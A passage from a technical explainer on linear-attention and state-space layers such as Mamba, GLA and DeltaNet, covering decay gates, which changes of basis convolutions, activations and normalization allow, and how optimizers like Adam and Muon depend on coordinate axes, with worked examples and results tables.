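| One fixed factor per head | 16.55 |
| One input-dependent factor per head | 15.56 |
| One input-dependent factor per key-side coordinate | 14.77 |

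Most of the improvement comes from adding any decay, which lowers perplexity by 29%. Making the decay factor depend on the input lowers it by a further 6%, and giving each coordinate its own factor lowers it by another 5%.

A model can also get more decay rates by using more heads, each with one decay factor. But if the total number of key and value coordinates stays the same, doubling the number of heads halves the size of the state, whereas per-dimension gates add decay rates without shrinking it. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of heads in GLA from four to eight, its perplexity rose from 14.77 to 15.29.

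Qin and colleagues compared scalar and per-dimension decay more systematically. They took the formulas that four existing layers use to compute decay and built a scalar and a per-dimension version of each, within the same surrounding architecture. They trained every version at three sizes on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. To keep the parameter counts close, they computed the per-dimension factors through a low-rank map, as GLA does. Each cell gives the scalar loss first and the per-dimension loss second:

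| Decay formula | 160 million parameters | 410 million | 1.45 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 2.960 / 2.947 | 2.733 / 2.720 | 2.529 / 2.513 |
| GLA | 3.008 / 2.975 | 2.769 / 2.743 | 2.550 / 2.530 |
| HGRN2 | 2.987 / 2.966 | 2.753 / 2.736 | 2.541 / 2.526 |
| LightNet | 3.032 / 3.027 | 2.787 / 2.784 | 2.574 / 2.561 |

Per-dimension decay had the lower loss in all twelve comparisons, but the differences were small, from 0.003 to 0.033, or 0.3% to about 3% in perplexity. Average accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tests was higher with per-dimension decay in eight comparisons, lower in three and equal in one.

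The formula for the decay factors mattered about as much as their number. Mamba-2's formula with a single factor beat GLA's formula with separate factors at every model size, though only by 0.001 at the largest. Qin and colleagues attribute such results to the typical value of the decay factors. The best models had median factors around 0.8, while some layers with GLA's formula had medians near 0.2 and so lost most of their state at every token.

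They also tested transitions that add a low-rank term to the diagonal, the class that includes Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. When the decay factors started near 0.99, using a separate factor for each dimension instead of a single scalar reduced the loss from 2.941 to 2.920 at the smallest size and from 2.507 to 2.498 at the largest. At the middle size, the scalar version had a slightly lower loss, 2.717 against 2.719.

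Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Linear Attention*, found a much larger gap between complete layers. They trained Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention models with 374 million parameters and equal state sizes on 15 billion tokens. Kimi Delta Attention's perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 16% lower than Gated DeltaNet's (23.4 against 27.7). Its average accuracy was 46.6% against 45.0% on common-sense tests and 20.3% against 19.2% on recall tests. In Qin and colleagues' middle-sized models with a low-rank term, separate factors lowered Wikipedia perplexity by only 2%, from 29.1 to 28.5, so the gate alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap in Lee and colleagues' results.

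*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) compares scalar and per-channel gates within a single layer, a variant of Kimi Delta Attention with two additional gates that control how it reads and accumulates information. Of the four combinations, making both gates per-channel gave the lowest perplexities and the highest average score on common-sense tasks.

Separate gates do not guarantee a better model. When Zhang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, RetNet had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than GLA (17.3 versus 17.6). RetNet's state was twice as large, which may have made up for its simpler decay. At 2.7 billion parameters, GLA had the lower perplexity (15.5 versus 15.8).

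### What a scalar gate cannot do

Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, prove that a scalar gate limits what a layer can learn from the examples in its input. In their setting, a one-layer model reads pairs of feature vectors x_i and labels y_i from several related linear tasks. It then has to predict the label for a new feature vector x. With a scalar gate and a restricted form of the weights, its prediction is

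x^T P (ω_1 x_1 y_1 + … + ω_n x_n y_n)

Here P is the product of the query weights and the transposed key weights. The two matrices matter only through this product, so any T inserted between them cancels, as in Mamba-2. If each key-side coordinate has its own gate, the gate factors sit between the two matrices, so the matrices no longer combine into one product.

The weight ω_i is the product of all the gates after example i. Each gate is at most 1, so an earlier example can never have more weight than a later one, even when the earlier task is more relevant to the new question. Li and colleagues prove that a scalar gate can reach the best possible weighting if the tasks are uncorrelated, have the same number of examples and appear in order of increasing relevance, with markers between them. A vector of gates can reach it without these conditions on the tasks. In their experiments with two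 tasks, the scalar-gated model missed the optimum when the first task was more relevant, and the vector-gated model matched it.

A layer with separate gates can store each label in two coordinates, one that keeps every label and one that erases the first task's labels when the second task begins. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves a weight of 1 on the first task and 0 on the second task, which no scalar gate can do.

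The vector gate in this proof acts on the value side, whereas GLA's acts on the key side, so the theorem does not apply to GLA directly. But the same method works on the key side if the keys have room for two copies of each feature vector. The query has a positive sign for one copy and a negative sign for the other. The two copies must decay differently, so a rotation that mixed them would destroy the weighting.

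## Convolutions, activations and gates that fix the axes again

Mamba-2's recurrence gives the same output after any invertible change of basis T on the key side, provided that T multiplies every write vector B_t and T^-T multiplies every read vector C_t. But the layer computes these vectors from each token, so T is a symmetry of the layer's weights only if some other setting of the weights produces T B_t and T^-T C_t at every token. Almost no T meets this condition in Mamba-2.

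To produce B_t and C_t, Mamba-2 and typical DeltaNet layers first apply a linear projection, which multiplies the token's vector u_t by a weight matrix. A short convolution then mixes each coordinate with the same coordinate at the last few tokens, and the activation function SiLU acts on each coordinate separately. DeltaNet also scales the result to length 1. The table shows which maps remain allowed when each operation is the only one between the projection and the recurrence or, for the gate, between the recurrence and the final linear map.

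| Operation | Maps that survive |
|---|---|
| None (linear projection only) | Any invertible map |
| Convolution with a different filter for each coordinate | Rescaling, sign flips and reordering |
| Convolution with one filter for all coordinates | Any invertible map |
| SiLU | Reordering |
| Normalization without learned gains | Any orthogonal map |
| Normalization with a different learned gain for each coordinate | Rescaling, sign flips and reordering |
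| Elementwise output gate (value side) | Rescaling, sign flips and reordering |

The first row repeats an earlier result. Plain linear maps can absorb any T because T W_B and T^-T W_C are also possible weight matrices.

### Convolutions

Let p_t be the output of the projection. The convolution computes

D_0 p_t + D_1 p_(t-1) + D_2 p_(t-2) + …

where each D_j is a diagonal matrix that holds every coordinate's filter weight for an input from j tokens back. To produce T times this sum from the rotated projection T p_t, the layer would need the filter matrices T D_j T⁻¹. It can store only diagonal ones. This is the condition that applied to decay factors, with filter weights in their place, so coordinates with different filters cannot mix.

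Suppose one coordinate's filter passes on only the current token and another's passes on only the previous token. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new coordinate's output would have to be half the sum of its own current and previous values, plus half of the other new coordinate's current value minus its previous value. A per-channel convolution has no weights for the other coordinate's values.

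A filter's scale doesn't affect whether coordinates can mix, because the projection can absorb it. The filters (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) differ only by a factor of two, so their coordinates can mix as if the filters were equal. B and C have separate filters, and T acts on both, so two key-side coordinates can mix only if their filters are proportional in both B and C.

### SiLU

SiLU multiplies a number p by the logistic function of p, so SiLU(p) = p/(1 + e^(−p)). Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones become almost zero.

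T is allowed only if some matrix M satisfies T SiLU(p) = SiLU(M p) for every vector p. Each entry on the left is a sum of functions of single coordinates of p, while each entry on the right is SiLU of a weighted sum of coordinates. Because SiLU is curved, the right side splits into separate terms only if the weighted sum contains a single coordinate. Every row of M therefore has one nonzero entry, c, and the matching entry t of T must satisfy t SiLU(p) = SiLU(cp). Near zero, SiLU(p) is approximately p/2 + p²/4. Matching the two powers of p gives t = c and t = c², so both equal 1 and T can only reorder the coordinates. ReLU also allows T to scale coordinates by positive numbers, because it commutes with such scaling.

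For example, take a single score C^T B where both vectors are (1, 0) before the activation. The table shows several changes made to the vectors at that point, each of which would preserve the score in a purely linear layer.

| Change before the activation | Score without SiLU | Score with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.534 |
| Swap the two coordinates | 1 | 0.534 |
| Double B and halve C | 1 | 0.548 |
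| Rotate both by 45 degrees anticlockwise | 1 | 0.449 |
| Rotate both by 45 degrees clockwise | 1 | 0.279 |
| Flip the sign of the first coordinate in both | 1 | 0.072 |

The anticlockwise rotation turns each vector into (0.707, 0.707). SiLU maps 0.707 to 0.474, and 2 × 0.474² is 0.449. The sign flip, which a convolution would have allowed, changes the result the most, because SiLU maps 1 to 0.731 but −1 to −0.269.

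One can still rotate B and C after the activation. The vector (0.731, 0) becomes (0.517, 0.517), the score stays at 0.534, and the recurrence gives the same outputs. But this adds a step that the original layer lacks. Sometimes no input to SiLU could give the rotated vector. For example, the clockwise rotation would require an entry of −0.517, and SiLU never goes below about −0.278.

How firmly SiLU fixes the axes depends on its inputs. If the vectors before activation are (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0), the anticlockwise rotation lowers the score by about 3% instead of 16%, because SiLU is nearly linear close to zero. If they are (10, 0), the same rotation changes the score by less than 1%, while the clockwise one halves it. When entries are large, a rotation has little effect on the score unless it makes some of them negative.

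### Normalization

A normalization step divides a vector by its length (L2 normalization) or by the root mean square of its entries (RMS normalization). The results all have the same length, so T must preserve length. This rules out shears and rescalings but allows every orthogonal T, including all rotations.

Many normalization layers then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If B has gains g_n and C has gains f_n, the score becomes the sum over n of f_n g_n times the product of the two normalized entries. Because the gains enter only through the products f_n g_n, doubling a gain in B and halving the matching gain in C leaves the score unchanged, so the freedom to rescale coordinates returns.

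Which rotations preserve the score now depends on whether these products are equal. Suppose the normalized vectors are both (1, 0) and the products are 2 and 1, so the score is 2. After both vectors rotate by 45 degrees, each coordinate contributes half its product, and the score falls to 1.5. If both products were 2, the score would stay at 2. In general, two coordinates can rotate into each other only if their products have the same absolute value.

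Gains usually start at 1, so a layer with normalization and no other elementwise step begins with full rotational freedom. Training can then make the products differ, much as it does with tied decay factors in a diagonal model.

### The value side

A change of basis on the value side multiplies the inputs x_t by an invertible matrix S, which a later operation has to undo. Mamba-2 passes x_t through its own convolution and SiLU, and SiLU alone restricts S to reordering the channels within each head.

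The gate after the recurrence also restricts S. Mamba-2 multiplies each output entry by a gate, SiLU(z), computed from the current token, and then applies the final linear map. If this map came directly after the recurrence, it could undo S. Because the gate comes between them, S must commute with a diagonal matrix of gate values that changes at every token, so it cannot mix two channels whose gates ever differ.

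Suppose a head outputs (2, 0) and the gate values are (1, 0.2). The gated output is (2, 0). If S first rotates the output by 45 degrees to (1.414, 1.414), the gate turns it into (1.414, 0.283). Rotating back gives (1.2, −0.8) instead of (2, 0).

Mamba-2 also normalizes the gated output, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as an addition for stability. Learned gains here do not fix the axes, unlike gains on B and C, because the final linear map comes right after them and can absorb any change. Nazari and Rusch describe typical DeltaNet layers as applying no gate and only normalizing the output before the final map. These output steps alone would allow every orthogonal S, so only the convolution and SiLU on the values fix DeltaNet's value-side axes.

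### Mamba and Mamba-2 fix the axes in different places

Mamba computes B_t and C_t with linear maps from the channel inputs after the convolution and SiLU, so nothing between those maps and the recurrence restricts T. But the decay rates within each channel differ, so the recurrence allows T only to rescale and relabel the state coordinates. Mamba-2 uses equal decay rates, which remove this restriction, but it applies a convolution and SiLU to B and C, which restrict T again.

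| Layer | Decay rates within a channel | Last steps before B and C enter the recurrence | Key-side maps that the whole layer allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Different | Linear map | Rescaling and reordering |
| Mamba-2 | Equal | Convolution and SiLU | Reordering |

When Dao and Gu changed how the layer produces B and C, they moved all the projections to the start of the block so that they could run in parallel, which is more efficient. When several GPUs share a layer, this halves the number of times they have to synchronize.

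So neither layer has the rotational freedom that equal decay rates seem to allow. A designer who wanted it on the key side would have to combine Mamba-2's single decay factor with Mamba's linear B and C.

The axes also mean different things in the two layers. State coordinates in Mamba differ in how quickly they decay. In Mamba-2, all the key-side coordinates of a head decay at the same rate, so a head has no separate long-term and short-term coordinates. Its coordinates differ in when the layer writes to them, because each entry of B_t passes through its own filter and activation. Since the activation gives each entry a privileged axis, it is reasonable to ask which tokens make a given entry large, though, as with neurons, the answer may not be simple.

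### Rotating DeltaNet's keys and queries

DeltaNet raises the same problem, and here it has affected practical work. Nazari and Rusch wanted to shrink the state of trained models, and began by asking which changes of basis the recurrence allows. For each value channel, the transition is a_t (I − β_t B_t B_t^T), with a_t = 1 in the version without decay. Since a_t is a single number, it plays no part in the argument. A change of basis turns the matrix in brackets into

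I − β_t (T B_t)(T^-T B_t)^T

In the delta rule, the same key must appear on both sides of the outer product, so T B_t and T^-T B_t must be parallel. Equivalently, T^T T B_t must be parallel to B_t. If keys can point in any direction, T^T T must be a multiple of the identity, so T is orthogonal apart from an overall scale. Scaling keys to length 1 fixes that scale.

Conversely, every orthogonal T preserves the form of the update. Because T^-T = T, both copies of the key become T B_t. The query also becomes T C_t, so keys and queries undergo the same rotation.

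We can check this with the example from the previous section, where a memory holds the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the new key is (0.6, 0.8). The new value is 5, β = 1, and there is no decay. The rotation matrix is the 53-degree one used earlier, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Old key | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| New key | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| State before the update | (3, 0) | (1.8, −2.4) |
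| Value returned for the new key | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Correction | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| State after the update | (4.92, 2.56) | (5, −2.4) |
| Output when the query is the old key | 4.92 | 4.92 |

This result suggests compressing the state by rotating the keys so that the first few coordinates capture most of their variation, as principal component analysis does, and dropping the rest. This saves computation only if T is merged into the projection weights, which come before the convolution. A dense rotation would then mix channels that have different filters.

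Nazari and Rusch therefore allow T only to select whole channels. Deleting a channel removes its row of projection weights and its filter, but leaves the other channels' filters in place. They removed about half of the key channels this way with a modest increase in perplexity. They point out that the convolution also rules out rotating the state to spread out unusually large values, a technique engineers use to compress transformers to low numerical precision.

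Their appendix considers what general rotations would require. The exact filter matrix in the rotated basis is T D_j T^T, which is dense. For a head with 128 key channels and filters that span four tokens, the convolution would grow from 512 weights to 65,536. The appendix also derives the best per-channel substitute, assuming the rotated channels are uncorrelated. Each new filter is then a weighted average of the old ones, with the squared entries of T as the weights. In the earlier example with one filter for the current token and one for the previous token, a 45-degree rotation gives both channels the same filter, (0.5, 0.5).

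Alternatively, all channels in a head can share one filter. The convolution then multiplies the whole vector by one number at each lag, and this commutes with any matrix. Sharing removes the convolution's restriction but not that of the SiLU that follows, so reordering the channels is still the only change of basis that keeps the layer's output exactly the same. This may partly explain why compression by principal components worked far better with shared filters than with separate ones, but still did worse than selecting channels.

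### How much models need these operations

The evidence suggests that convolutions and activations on B and C are not essential to performance. If they were, the rotational freedom of the recurrence would matter little in practice.

Dao and Gu compared activation functions for B and C in small Mamba-2 models. Perplexity was 11.66 with SiLU and 0.7% lower, at 11.58, with no activation. The difference could be chance, but there is no evidence here that SiLU is needed. Giving every head its own B and C had a larger effect, raising perplexity by 0.40 in the experiment described earlier. Dropping SiLU alone would not restore the rotations, because a convolution with separate filters would still allow only rescaling, sign flips and reordering.

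Shared filters cost somewhat more, at least on some tests. Nazari and Rusch trained three DeltaNet models with 370 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and changed only how widely the layer shares its filters:

| Filters | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each channel | 29.8 | 37.0 | 44.2% |
| One for each head | 29.5 | 40.4 | 43.8% |
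| One for all heads | 29.3 | 40.4 | 43.2% |

Sharing filters slightly improved prediction of Wikipedia text but made LAMBADA perplexity about 9% worse. Most of the loss in accuracy came from sharing across heads, which rotations within a head do not require. In an ordinary DeltaNet, the filters within some heads were also very similar after training. In those heads, the convolution restricts rotations only weakly, as nearly equal decay factors do.

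Mamba-3 goes furthest, because it drops both the convolution and the activation that follows it. Lahoti and colleagues tested this choice in models with 440 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 15.72 |
| Mamba-3 with a short convolution added | 15.85 |
| Mamba-3 without biases on B and C | 16.49 |
| Mamba-3 without the biases or the trapezoidal update | 16.68 |

The trapezoidal update, mentioned earlier, adds part of the previous token's write to the state along with the current token's. Adding the convolution back makes the model slightly worse, but the last two rows show that the convolution did not simply become unnecessary. Lahoti and colleagues argue that the biases and the trapezoidal update together take over its role.

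Neither replacement restricts T. The trapezoidal update is a convolution over two tokens that works like a shared filter, except that its weights depend on the input. Mixing neighbouring tokens thus seems to help these models, but it does not require a separate filter for each coordinate.

At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 reached a perplexity of 10.35, against 10.47 for Mamba-2. This shows that a layer can be competitive without the convolution and activation. The two models also differ in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing them.

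### What Mamba-3 leaves free

To produce its write vector, Mamba-3 applies a linear projection and an RMS normalization, adds a bias, and then rotates each pair of coordinates by an angle that depends on the tokens so far. The read vector goes through the same steps.

If each pair has its own angle, the recurrence allows T to rotate and scale each pair's plane independently, which gives 64 free angles and 64 free scales when N = 128. Normalization without gains removes the freedom to scale, because T must then preserve length. The 64 angles remain free, and the biases rotate with their planes. Each head has its own biases, but the heads in a group share the normalized vectors, so they must share one T.

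Standard RMS normalization also has learned gains. A plane can then turn by an arbitrary angle only if its two gains in B have the same absolute value and its two gains in C do too. Without rotations, the condition concerned only the products of the gains. It is stricter here because the rotations multiply B and C by matrices that mix the two coordinates, so the gains no longer combine as simple products. If the gains within each plane differ, T can rescale the plane or turn it by a multiple of 90 degrees.

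| Key side of Mamba-3, N = 128 | Free scales | Free angles |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence with separate angles | 64 | 64 |
| With normalization, no gains | 0 | 64 |
| With normalization and gains equal within each plane | 64 | 64 |
| With normalization and unequal gains | 64 | 0 |

If the gains start at 1, they are equal within each plane, so the third row applies when training begins. The angles are free, and the gains can absorb a rescaling by increasing in B and decreasing in C. The last row applies once the gains within each plane differ.

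The biases start with every entry equal to 1, which seems to tie them to the axes. Lahoti and colleagues found that performance depends little on the starting values as long as they are positive:

| Starting values of the biases | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 1 | 15.72 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 15.76 |
| Random between −1 and 1 | 16.07 |
| All 0 | 16.57 |

Whether an entry is positive depends on the choice of axes, but positive entries also make the biases of B and C point in similar directions, and the inner product of the two biases does not change when both turn together. With 128 coordinates, this inner product is 128 when every entry is 1, about 32 on average for random values between 0 and 1, and zero on average for random values between −1 and 1. It adds the same amount to the score between any two tokens, as long as the planes have turned little between them, which fits the suggestion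 by Lahoti and colleagues that the biases act like a convolution. Alignment between the biases could therefore explain much of the pattern without referring to single coordinates, although it does not explain why random values between −1 and 1 did better than zeros.

On the value side, Mamba-3 drops the convolution and activation, which makes x_t a linear function of the token, but it keeps the elementwise output gate. S can therefore rescale, flip or reorder the channels of a head but cannot rotate them. The variant that writes several outer products per token adds a second restriction. To save parameters, it computes one value vector and multiplies each copy of it entry by entry by a different learned vector. These multipliers act like the filter weights of a convolution, so two channels can mix only if their multipliers are proportional across the copies. Even without the gate, this variant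 would generally allow no rotation of its value channels.

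## How the optimizer can pick out axes that the loss ignores

Suppose a layer combines Mamba-2's single decay factor with plain linear maps for B_t and C_t, so that nothing in its design restricts the key-side axes. If u_t is the token's vector, then B_t = W_B u_t and C_t = W_C u_t, and the score between two tokens is

C_t^T B_s = u_t^T W_C^T W_B u_s

The loss therefore depends on the two weight matrices only through their product M = W_C^T W_B. But training updates W_B and W_C separately, and those updates can depend on how M is split between the two matrices.

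### How training narrows the freedom to rotations

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. By the chain rule, the gradient for W_B is W_C G and the gradient for W_C is W_B G^T, so a larger W_C means larger steps for W_B.

In the smallest case, W_B and W_C are single numbers b and c. A small step of gradient descent changes their product by an amount proportional to b² + c². The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, but b² + c² is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second, so the second product changes about fifty times as much. Two models that differ only by a rescaling therefore have the same loss, but gradient descent can change them by different amounts.

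As the steps become very small, gradient descent approaches a continuous process called gradient flow. Under gradient flow, W_B W_B^T and W_C W_C^T both change at the rate −(W_C G W_B^T + W_B G^T W_C^T), so the difference

W_C W_C^T − W_B W_B^T

stays constant. In the example, c² − b² stays at 0 for the first pair and at −99.99 for the second. A pair is balanced when the difference is zero. Weights that start close to zero stay nearly balanced, and balanced full-rank pairs with the same product differ only by an orthogonal matrix, as explained earlier.

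Weight decay moves unbalanced pairs towards balance. If it shrinks both matrices at rate λ during gradient flow, the difference decays as exp(−2λt).

Neither effect favours particular axes. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a map that preserves the product also preserves the total squared weight of every pair if and only if the map is orthogonal. Weight decay therefore penalizes all rotated copies of a model equally.

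### Why Adam depends on the axes

An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training path. Here the rotation multiplies both W_B and W_C by the same orthogonal matrix T. The product M and its gradient G stay the same, so the gradients for the two matrices become T W_C G and T W_B G^T. These gradients rotate with the weights, so the optimizer is rotation-equivariant if its step rotates with them too.

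Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so its step rotates. Momentum only averages past gradients and preserves this property.

Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, also doesn't pick out axes. It computes the singular value decomposition of the momentum matrix, A Σ V^T, and replaces the singular values in Σ with ones, which gives the step A V^T. If a rotation T changes the momentum to T A Σ V^T, the step becomes T A V^T, which is the original step rotated by T.

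Adam divides each entry's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and squaring does not commute with rotation. For example, the 53-degree rotation from the earlier examples turns a gradient of (3, 4) into (5, 0). Squaring the entries of the rotated gradient gives (25, 0), while rotating the squared entries (9, 16) gives (18.2, 2.4).

The table shows the first step of each optimizer for this gradient, before multiplying by the learning rate. Scalar-Adam is a variant of Adam that uses one average of squared gradients for all entries.

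| Optimizer | Original start | Rotated start, step rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Muon | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Scalar-Adam | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Under Adam, the two versions of the model therefore move in different directions. They stay equivalent only if T just reorders coordinates or flips their signs.

Singh also gives a general test for optimizers that take the steepest step under some measure of a matrix's size. If rotation leaves that measure unchanged, the optimizer is rotation-equivariant. Muon passes this test because its measure is the largest singular value, which rotation does not change. Adam's corresponding measure is the largest absolute entry, which the rotation above changes from 4 to 5.

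Mamba-2's official code stores the weights for B, C and several other quantities in one large matrix. The argument for Muon still holds, because rotating only the rows for B and C multiplies the large matrix by an orthogonal matrix. Lau and Su (2026) show in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* that when orthogonal matrices multiply the weights on either side, steps of Muon's kind rotate the same way.

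However, engineers who use Muon usually train vectors such as biases with AdamW. In Mamba-3, using AdamW for the biases on B and C would make training depend on the axes again.

### Nine optimizers on one recovery problem

To test whether this difference affects the solution that training reaches, Singh used matrix sensing, a problem with a known answer. The target is a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3. Training uses only 462 random weighted sums of the matrix's entries. Since there are 1,600 entries, infinitely many matrices fit the data, most of them with a higher rank.

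The model is a product of two 40 by 40 factors that start close to zero, and rotating both factors leaves the product unchanged. Singh trained it without weight decay until it fitted the data almost perfectly, then measured its distance from the target relative to the target's size. For each optimizer, the table gives the average over three runs at the best learning rate.

| Optimizer | Rotation-equivariant | Recovery error |
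|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 |

The two groups do not overlap even in single runs, but other results separate them less clearly. With twice as many training steps, Signum recovered larger targets almost exactly, while Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes. Singh also built a rotation-equivariant optimizer that did worse than Adam on the original problem, with an error of 0.61.

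Adam's dependence on the axes explains only part of its error. Singh changed Adam so that all the entries a rotation can mix share one step size, while other entries keep their own. This change made Adam rotation-equivariant and closed about 30% of the gap to scalar-Adam. The rest of the gap comes from the remaining differences in step size, which make weak directions grow too quickly.

A further experiment kept the data and the starting product fixed and changed only the basis of the two factors. Random rotations changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs moved the starting weights just as far but changed the result only by rounding error. The rotations made Adam's recovery neither better nor worse on average, because the starting weights came from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction.

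### Rotated twins in attention

An attention head without biases or normalization on its queries and keys has the same symmetry as the state-space layer above, with W_Q and W_K in place of W_C and W_B. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair saw the same data in the same order, but before training, Singh multiplied W_Q and W_K in every head of one model by a random rotation. The two models therefore computed the same function at the start.

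As a control, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷ in the weights. The table gives the relative difference between the two models' outputs:

| Optimizer and pair | After step 1 | After step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, rotated | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, rotated | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 |
| Scalar-Adam, rotated | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 |
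| Muon, rotated | 0.0000002 | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise | 0.0000003 | 0.87 |

With Adam, the rotated models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products W_Q^T W_K differed by 56% on average. Rotation alone cannot change this product, so the heads had learned different functions. With Muon, the rotated models also ended far apart, but so did the noise pair, which suggests numerical instability rather than dependence on the axes.

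The separation did not make either Adam model noticeably better. In repeated runs, the accuracies of the two models never differed by more than 0.0023. The same first-step separation appeared in two six-layer models trained on text, and their final losses were nearly equal, at 1.579 and 1.585.

The timing of the rotation also mattered. When Singh rotated the text model at the start, averaging the weights of the two trained models raised the loss by about 0.04, even after realigning their heads. When the models shared their first 100 training steps before the rotation, the increase was below 0.004. With 300 shared steps, the increase disappeared, although the products still ended 28% apart. Adam thus still depends on the basis after early training, but this no longer affects whether the two solutions can merge.

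### When features line up with the axes

These results show that Adam's path depends on the basis. Singh did not test whether individual query or key coordinates came to represent anything.

If the starting weights are equally likely in every rotation, a rotation-equivariant optimizer keeps the trained weights equally likely in every rotation too, so features have no general tendency to align with the axes. Adam removes this guarantee, but that alone does not make features align with the axes.

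Better evidence of alignment comes from the transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. They also rotated the finished model, which barely changed its loss, so the model did not seem to need these axes to work with limited numerical precision.

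They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the extremes disappeared from the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the extremes reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When every connection had its own rotation, they almost vanished there too. The effect therefore seems to require many layers that work in the same basis. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, but Elhage and colleagues had not compared it with another optimizer.

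Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *From Attention to Activation* by measuring kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few coordinates dominate. Kurtosis reached 140 in a GPT-2 model trained with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, but stayed at about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. *S2D* (2026) cites a separate comparison with the same pattern.

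The model trained with gradient descent also made the worst predictions, so poor training might have explained why it had no extreme coordinates. Kaul and colleagues addressed this with OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient into another basis, applies Adam there and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam removed the extreme coordinates without making the model worse. Together with a change to the attention softmax, it lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

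OrthoAdam's path still depends on a basis, because Adam scales each coordinate separately. But that basis now differs from the one in which the model stores its activations, so a path can depend on a basis without leaving extreme values on the model's own axes.

Extreme values in a coordinate are weak evidence that the coordinate means anything. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were extreme whatever the input, and they suspect that the extreme values are a by-product of the optimizer and don't represent any feature of the text.

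There is less evidence on Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on the other two. Tuning starts from a model that is already trained, so this is weak evidence about training from scratch.

The choice of basis can also affect how fast Adam learns. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates and found that rotating all of GPT-2's parameters together slowed training by 16%. Rotating only the weights that enter the same output did not slow it. Their rotations were not generally symmetries of the loss. In the symmetric state-space layer, rotating W_B and W_C together should not slow Adam on average if the starting weights are Gaussian, for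 the same reason that no basis was best in Singh's experiment.

Designers can also give the loss a preferred direction on purpose. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) added random, untrained biases to the queries. Since these biases cannot rotate with the weights, a head can learn to attend more to some tokens by pointing their keys along the biases' average direction. In their models, heads amplified recognizable classes of tokens this way. This direction is meaningful under any optimizer because the model's outputs depend on it.

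### What carries over to state-space models

No published experiment appears to have trained rotated copies of a state-space model to see whether they separate. The studies above used transformers and products of two matrices.

A layer with one decay factor and linear B and C has the same symmetry as an attention head, so it follows algebraically that Adam's first step will generally separate two rotated copies of the layer. We can only infer how far apart the copies would end up and whether the state's coordinates would acquire separate meanings. Many layers share the residual stream's basis, while each state-space layer has its own key-side basis. If extreme coordinates arise mainly when many layers work in the same basis, Adam may produce less extreme coordinates in the state than in the stream.

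*Muon Meets Mamba* (Battalov, Kramin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. They trained Mamba-2 models with 130 million parameters, varying which weight matrices Muon updated. After a billion tokens, the loss was 3.418 with AdamW throughout, 3.387 with Muon on the input matrix, which includes the weights for B and C, and 3.302 with Muon on the output matrix alone.

Battalov and colleagues also measured the singular values of these matrices. Those for B and C were already fairly even under AdamW, and Muon hardly changed them. But rotating W_B or W_C leaves its singular values unchanged, so these measurements cannot show whether the state's contents line up with its axes.

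Singh's method of training rotated pairs could test this part of the question directly, but not on an unmodified Mamba-2, because the model's convolution and SiLU would make the rotated copy a different function before training began.

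## What measurements on trained models show

Mamba-2's convolution and SiLU fix the axes of its key side, and Adam's optimization path also depends on the axes, but neither fact shows that a trained model stores separate things in separate coordinates. Testing that requires comparing the coordinates of a trained state with other directions in the same state.

One can easily rotate the hidden state in Mamba-2 by multiplying every write vector B_t and read vector C_t in a group, after SiLU, by the same random orthogonal matrix. The outputs stay exactly the same, but each new coordinate is a random mixture of the old ones. If a measurement gives the same result before and after this rotation, that result is not evidence that the original axes are special.

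### Two signs of alignment

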